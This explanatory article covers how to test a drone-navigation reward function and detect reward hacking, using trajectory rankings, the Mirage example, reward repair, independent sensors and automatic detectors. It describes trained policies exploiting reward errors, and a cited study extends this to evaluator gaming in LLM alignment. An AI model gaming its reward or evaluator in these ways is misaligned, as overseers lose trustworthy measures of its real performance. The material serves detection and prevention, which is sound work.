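Here is an invented ranking of flights in the round room, with their calculated NAVREN-RL returns rounded to whole numbers. The flights start from the same spot, and the returns exclude the few steps needed to get into position.

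| Flight of up to 100 steps | Designer's rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Flies back and forth without a crash | 1 | 30 |
| Turns left and right beside the wall | 2 (tied) | 56 |
| Spins in the middle | 2 (tied) | 30 |
| Virtual crash after 50 steps | 4 | 14 |

The four flights make six pairs. The three pairs that include the crash are in the same order in both rankings, so $P$ is 3. Flying and turning beside the wall are reversed, so $Q$ is 1. Flying and spinning tie only in the ranking by return, and the two ways of hovering tie only in the designer's ranking, so $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are both 1. The coefficient is $2/\sqrt{5 \times 5}$, or 0.4.

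The coefficient doesn't depend on how serious a disagreement is. If the designer considered the two ways of hovering equally bad but the reward slightly favoured one, the coefficient would fall, just as it does for the reversal of flying and hovering. The individual pairs are therefore worth checking as well as the coefficient.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing flights that differ clearly in behaviour, such as human demonstrations or flights by partly trained policies. In a small grid task, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it.

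Designing a reward is harder than choosing between two existing ones. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Landers trained on the resulting rewards reached the pad in 63% of tests when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Each group had only five or six people and results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the coefficient, practitioners adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

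The coefficient may need more data to predict the results of training. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably better than chance which trained driver would be preferred. Their system collected only ten per round for at most four rounds, so they doubt that the filter helped much. A full ranking of 12 flights provides 66 comparisons, which is also fewer than 100.

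### When ordinary flights contain no warning

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own measure. In their test, a simulated agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was calculated using steps by a random policy, steps by an expert, and a mixture of both. The table compares Mirage with two rewards learned from data. Returns closer to zero are better.

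| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | Below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is almost indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's steps, yet training on it produced by far the worst policy. The random policy rarely reached the misleading spot, and the expert had no need to go near it. The mixture revealed the problem because its runs often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

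A careful pilot is like the expert in this test. If the pilot never turns towards a glass-walled alcove, no correlation or ranking computed from the pilot's flights can show that a trained policy would earn a high reward there. A better test set would include flights that follow the pilot's route and turn in random directions from many points along it.

### Searching for bad scenes

Random turns find bad scenes only by luck. With a simulator, a designer can search for them by varying the drone's position and heading and the obstacles' place, size and material. The aim is to find the scene $x$ with

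$$\max_x\; r(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x) < 0$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for the drone's next step and $c(x)$ is its clearance if it flies straight on. The program can start with random scenes, keep the ones with the highest reward among those that lead to a collision, and make small changes to them.

Some faults turn up quickly. In the sweep described earlier, about 8% of placements combine a high reward with a collision, if the near edge of the box is equally likely to be anywhere within a metre of the flight line on either side. A fault that affects one scene in 1,000 is harder to find. A test of 1,000 random scenes has a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 scenes.

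As with the sweep, the designer should run the search separately with exact and estimated depth. With estimated depth, the search will also find simulated pictures that confuse the network but would never occur in a real building, so the designer needs to check the worst cases against real photographs. The search also can't reveal problems with glass walls if the simulator has no glass.

Not every scene it finds will matter in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study with language models in mind, analyses policy gradient, a family of methods that directly raise the probability of high-scoring outputs. Reward errors had little effect if the wrongly scored output still scored low or if the starting policy rarely produced it. The harmful errors included high scores for bad outputs. Some errors helped, because mediocre outputs can stall training for a long time, and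 scoring them too low steers the policy away from them. For a drone, scoring hovering too low could help in the same way.

A designer might therefore ignore bad scenes that the starting policy almost never reaches. Luo and colleagues similarly used an untrained robot's attempts to predict the effects of training. But ignoring those scenes could be a mistake, because in Mirage the trained policy did badly even though random exploration rarely reached the misleading spot. The policy-gradient result also doesn't directly apply to NAVREN-RL, which uses Q-learning.

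### Repairing a reward from feedback

Once a designer has found a fault, rewriting the formula by hand may be enough. When the fault is hard to express as a formula, a program can learn a correction from a person's comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and add a learned term $g$:

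$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and collects runs from it and from a reference policy. A person compares the two policies' runs, and the program adjusts $g$ to fit the person's answers before the next round. This is the most demanding method here, and arguably only the first round of comparisons comes before the main training. But it tests the reward on behaviour that training produces, which a pilot's flights don't provide.

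The program could fix a wrongly ordered pair by raising the reward of the better run or lowering the reward of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the program towards lowering the worse one, because reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too high. Another penalty keeps $g$ near zero on pairs that the original reward ordered correctly. They reduce both penalties over time in case these assumptions are wrong.

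The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. In the game, an agent has to water tomatoes, but when it stands on one particular square, all the tomatoes look watered whether or not they are. This resembles a depth network that estimates open space where there is glass. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, usually with fewer comparisons, and still did so when the reference policy was untrained. A program, rather than people, judged the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors.

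With longer training, the repaired rewards produced the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, results eventually got worse, so a repair that works for one amount of training may not work for more.

A person watching the NAVREN-RL drone touch a glass panel would know that the flight was bad. $g$ would have to be about −1.39 to change the earlier reward of 0.394 for that step to −1, the reward for a virtual crash. But $g$ is calculated from the pictures and the action, so it would also lower the reward for the same action in any open room that looks the same.

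## How can one tell after training whether the drone met the real goal?

A high return after training shows only that the drone became good at earning the reward. To find out whether the drone covers ground without colliding, a designer has to fly it and measure the flights with a sensor that wasn't used to compute the reward. If the same depth network scores both the training and the test flights, a glass wall that the network misses will count as open space both times.

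### A separate sensor for the test

Several kinds of equipment can do this job. Each has gaps, so it helps to combine two of them.

| Source of the measurement | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contact sensor, or a jolt in the motion-sensor data | Collisions | Near misses |
| Motion capture (fixed cameras that track markers on the drone) | The drone's exact path | Any obstacle whose position nobody has measured |
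| LiDAR | Distance to the surfaces around the drone | Glass and mirrors |
| Simulator | Exact distances and contacts | Anything the designer left out of the simulated building |

The 2018 tests of NAVREN-RL mostly meet this standard. Anwar and Raychowdhury ended a flight when the drone hit something or got stuck turning left and right, and neither event depends on the depth map. The documentation for PEDRA, their later simulator, defines a crash as a low average depth but doesn't specify whether the same rule ends test flights. If so, the test may use the same signal as the reward.

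*Omni-IGN*'s simulated tests compare the depth estimates used by the drone's safety layer with the simulator's exact distances in 16 directions. The system caps all depths at three metres, so missing a glass panel half a metre away could produce an error of up to 2.5 metres, more than twice the largest error in the tests.

### What to record on each flight

The most important thing to record is each collision and where on the hull it happened, because a forward camera gives little warning of side impacts. *SIGN* (2025), a system that flies a drone to the place shown in a photograph, uses only a central horizontal strip of the depth image to avoid obstacles. The paper also mentions that the drone drifts slightly sideways when it turns on the spot. In NAVREN-RL's cluttered room, the passages were about a metre wide, which leaves a calculated 24 centimetres on each side of the AR.Drone. A drift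 of that size during a turn would cause a collision.

The smallest clearance on each flight shows how much luck was involved in avoiding a collision. Two drones might each fly 70 metres without hitting anything, one staying at least 40 centimetres from everything and the other passing within two centimetres of three chairs.

If the drone can fly in any direction, the designer should also record the angle between the camera and the direction of flight. *ScanDreamer* (2026) warns that if the reward ignores where the camera points, it can encourage the drone to fly sideways or backward into space it has barely observed.

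The time taken should be reported along with the distance flown. NAVREN-RL's test counts a drone as stuck after ten steps without forward movement, so a drone that repeatedly made nine turns and then one forward step would never be counted as stuck. It would take 2,876 steps to cover 71.9 metres, compared with 288 for a drone that only flew forward. A map of the floor area the drone has visited would also distinguish exploring from flying in a loop.

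Repeated flights help, but a few successes prove little. *SIGN*'s tests include ten flights for each pair of start and goal. A drone that fails 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten.

### NAVREN-RL's flights in the hallway

Anwar and Raychowdhury compared NAVREN-RL with three other ways of steering the drone. The first always flew it straight ahead. The second used a network trained on pictures taken by a person carrying cameras that faced left, right and forward. The third used a network to classify pictures as "crash" or "safe" and hand-written rules to steer.

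They placed the drone at the same five starting points for each method and measured its safe-flight distance, the average distance before failure. To see how much chance could affect it, suppose that the drone is equally likely to fail at every metre. If $n$ flights cover $T$ metres in total, the 95% range for the true average $\theta$ is

$$\frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2n}} \le \theta \le \frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2n}}$$

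For five flights, the two $\chi^2$ values from a standard statistical table are 20.48 and 3.25. The last column below is calculated from this formula, not taken from the paper.

| Method | Total distance | Average | 95% range for the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 80.7 m | 16.1 m | 8–50 m |
| Left, right and forward pictures | 162.9 m | 32.6 m | 16–100 m |
| Crash and safe pictures | 324.9 m | 65.0 m | 32–200 m |
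| NAVREN-RL | 359.5 m | 71.9 m | 35–221 m |

These flights are too few to tell whether NAVREN-RL was better than the crash-and-safe method. By the same calculation, its true average could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.1 times as long as the crash-and-safe method's. It would take about 750 flights with each method to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

NAVREN-RL's advantage over flying straight is more certain, since it flew 1.2 to 17 times as far. Results were similar in the cluttered room, where the average distances were 5.8 metres for NAVREN-RL, 5.0 for the crash-and-safe method and 1.3 for flying straight.

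These ranges assume that a drone is equally likely to fail at every metre, which may be wrong. If a drone always failed at the same awkward doorway, for example, its flights would be more alike than the assumption implies. The simulated flights of Singh and colleagues hint at this. Their longest distance in ten experiments was 1,451 metres, about 1.2 times the average of 1,231. If each experiment was one flight, the assumption implies that the longest of ten would typically be about 2.9 times the average. More even flights would narrow NAVREN-RL's ranges, and comparing the methods from each starting point could too, but the published totals don't allow either calculation.

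The ranges also leave out variation between training runs, because Anwar and Raychowdhury's results describe one trained network per method in each place. Training again could produce a better or worse policy, and extra flights with the same network wouldn't reveal that.

Later work in the PEDRA simulator, *RAPID-RL* (Kosta, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), used more flights, with 20 episodes from each of six starting points. It tested networks that can stop computing early when a picture is easy. The full network averaged 894.5 metres, the version that could stop early averaged 811.6, and the smallest network averaged 504.2.

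If all 120 flights are independent, the calculated range for the full network is about 750 to 1,080 metres. In that case, the smallest network is clearly worse, but the gap between the other two could be chance. If flights from the same starting point nearly repeat each other, there are effectively only six results, and the range widens to between 460 and 2,440 metres. Adding new starting points is therefore more useful than repeating flights from the same ones.

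### Crashes and stuck drones in one average

NAVREN-RL's safe-flight distance combines two kinds of failure. A flight that ends in a collision after 70 metres counts the same as one that ends at the same distance with the drone turning left and right in an empty space. The distance therefore doesn't show whether the drone is dangerous or useless, and these problems need different fixes.

The published average is consistent with very different levels of safety. If all five hallway flights ended in collisions, the drone collided once every 71.9 metres on average, though the true rate could fall anywhere in the wide range given above. If all five ended with the drone stuck, it flew 359.5 metres without a collision. From that distance, we can calculate that the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to one collision every 120 metres.

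A designer can avoid this by reporting separate counts of collisions and stuck drones per 100 metres. Papers also define safe-flight distance differently. In their 2019 follow-up, Anwar and Raychowdhury define it as the distance before a collision and don't mention stuck drones.

### The 16.1-metre figure

The 2019 follow-up lists NAVREN-RL's safe-flight distance in a real hallway as 16.1 metres. But in the 2018 paper, NAVREN-RL averaged 71.9 metres in the hallway, and 16.1 metres was the result for the drone that always flew straight.

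Someone may have copied the 16.1 metres from the wrong row. The hallway seems to be the same in both papers, but the follow-up used a DJI Tello instead of the Parrot, and each forward step was 0.5 metres instead of 0.25. The figure could therefore be a new measurement that happens to match the old one. The two papers don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

The choice of comparison figure affects the follow-up's conclusion about real flight. Anwar and Raychowdhury wanted to show that training only the last two layers of the network saves computation without hurting performance. The drone trained this way averaged 15.6 metres, which is 97% of 16.1 but only 22% of 71.9. The comparison with 71.9 isn't fair either, because that figure comes from a different drone.

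In 2025, Singh and colleagues cited both numbers alongside their own result of 58 metres, which they call a significant advance. This is 3.6 times the 16.1 metres but 19% below the 71.9 metres that Anwar and Raychowdhury first reported. Neither ratio shows which training method is better, because Singh and colleagues flew their drone in a test hall 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high. If all ten of their flights ended in failure, the calculated 95% range for the average distance is 34 to 121 metres, almost entirely within the range for NAVREN-RL.

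To settle the comparison, someone would have to fly all the methods with the same drone, from the same starting points, in the same building.

### When return and distance agreed

The best evidence for these rewards comes from the follow-up's simulations. Anwar and Raychowdhury first trained every layer of a network in each of three buildings. They then trained only the last four, three or two layers of other networks, stopping when the return matched the first network's or after 300,000 steps. Finally, they flew each network from ten starting points.

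The table gives the safe-flight distances with the usual 25 actions. An asterisk marks a network whose return never reached the target.

| Building | Whole network | Last four layers | Last three layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 1,245.7 m | 1,209.0 m | 1,206.5 m | 1,187.5 m |
| Condo | 1,218.5 m | 1,196.6 m | 1,175.1 m | 512.1 m* |
| Twisty | 580.7 m | 573.2 m | 468.4 m* | 248.0 m* |

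Every network that reached the target return flew at least 95% as far as the whole network did. The three that fell short of that return flew 42%, 81% and 43% as far. Anwar and Raychowdhury write that distance and return correlate, but give no coefficient. In these buildings, a designer who chose networks by return would have avoided the worst ones.

The result doesn't carry over easily to NAVREN-RL, because the simulated drone couldn't turn on the spot. If the plotted return is the sum of rewards over a flight, return and distance both grow with every step the drone survives, which would account for some of the agreement between them.

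The follow-up doesn't specify where the depth values in its reward came from. If they were exact distances, the agreement is no evidence about rewards computed from estimated depth. The follow-up also gives no returns for its real flights, where such a comparison would have been most useful.

Long simulated flights are also a poor guide to real ones. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the simulated average was 1,231 metres, 21 times the real one, although they write that the simulated and real results closely matched. Differences between the simulated and real environments may explain part of this gap.

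### Comparing the two measures during training

A designer can also check during training. At regular intervals, the program can save a copy of the policy, switch off random exploration and fly the copy from a fixed set of starting points. It then plots the return alongside the independent measurements. If the return keeps rising while the drone starts to collide more or cover less ground, the designer stops training and goes back to an earlier copy.

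Here is an invented example, with 100 simulated flights in each test:

| Training steps | Average return | Average distance before contact | Share of time stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14 | 40 m | 5% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 85 m | 6% |
| 150,000 | 25 | 110 m | 9% |
| 200,000 | 29 | 60 m | 31% |

The last copy would look best on return alone, but the copy from 150,000 steps does better on both distance and time stuck. Each kind of failure needs its own column, because successes and one kind of failure can increase together, as they did in Luo and colleagues' robot-arm experiments.

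With more test flights, the designer can detect a smaller decline in distance. If failures are again equally likely at every metre, the designer can distinguish a fall of about 24% from chance with 100 flights per test, but would need a fall of 73% with only five.

Closely monitoring a real drone therefore takes a lot of flying. A hundred flights averaging 71.9 metres would require nearly 29,000 forward steps, while NAVREN-RL's entire training in the hallway used 3,000 data points. A designer could instead monitor training in a simulated copy of the building and use real flights only for the final test.

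The final test also needs starting points that the designer didn't use to choose the policy. Suppose 20 saved copies of the policy are equally good, with a true average of 100 metres per flight, and the designer tests each on five flights. The best-looking copy would average about 200 metres through luck alone, but on new flights it would average about 100.

### Automatic detectors

A program can also search training records for signs of reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. One flags an episode when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward moves away from its usual value. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards, measured over 50 steps, falls more than 0.5 below its level early in training.

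Another detector learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags unusual ones. It might flag a drone that begins to alternate between left and right turns, but not one that has done so from the start. The other detectors check for strange patterns in the reward, impossible scores and interference with the program that computes the reward.

Shihab and colleagues tested the detectors in 15 environments, including video games, simulated robots and small grids. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of these cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These percentages work out to about 375 cases caught, 84 missed and 103 false alarms.

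The alarms would be less reliable where reward hacking is rare. If it occurred in 2% of a drone's flights and the detectors made errors at the same rates, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

Shihab and colleagues found that reward hacking usually emerged gradually, but in 24% of cases it appeared suddenly, within about 10 to 20 episodes. A designer who tests a drone only every few hundred episodes could miss the change as it happens, and would need saved copies of the drone's policy from before the change.

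The detectors based on ratio and correlation are hard to use on a drone mainly because they need the true reward as an input. To measure it, a drone designer would still have to install a contact sensor or use a simulator's exact distances. Shihab and colleagues list the need for a well-defined true objective as a limit of their method. They did not test it on real robots, and they warn that it may perform worse outside simulation.

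### Stress tests for the reward

The three researchers revised their work in January 2026 under the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator stress test makes controlled changes to separate real improvement from gains that come from a weakness in the scoring, such as sensitivity to text formatting or a bug in a physics simulator. The 2025 version doesn't include such a test, so the figures above measure only the six detectors.

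A designer could adapt the idea to a trained drone by starting from the places where it earns the most reward. In a simulator, a program would replay the drone's recorded path and render the pictures again with different wallpaper or lighting, or with an opaque sheet over each glass panel. The clearance stays the same at every point, so the reward should hardly change. In the earlier glass example, covering the panel would lower the reward from 0.394 to −1, showing that the high reward came from a depth error.

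This version of the test can't detect a badly placed window, because new wallpaper doesn't change the reward when the distances are exact. The designer can find that fault by sliding a box across the picture, as in the earlier test.

The test is harder to run on a real drone, which never flies exactly the same path twice. Covering the glass also changes the pictures the policy receives, so the drone may turn away before it reaches the recorded position. A tester would have to put the drone on a stand at that position and compare the rewards with the glass covered and uncovered.
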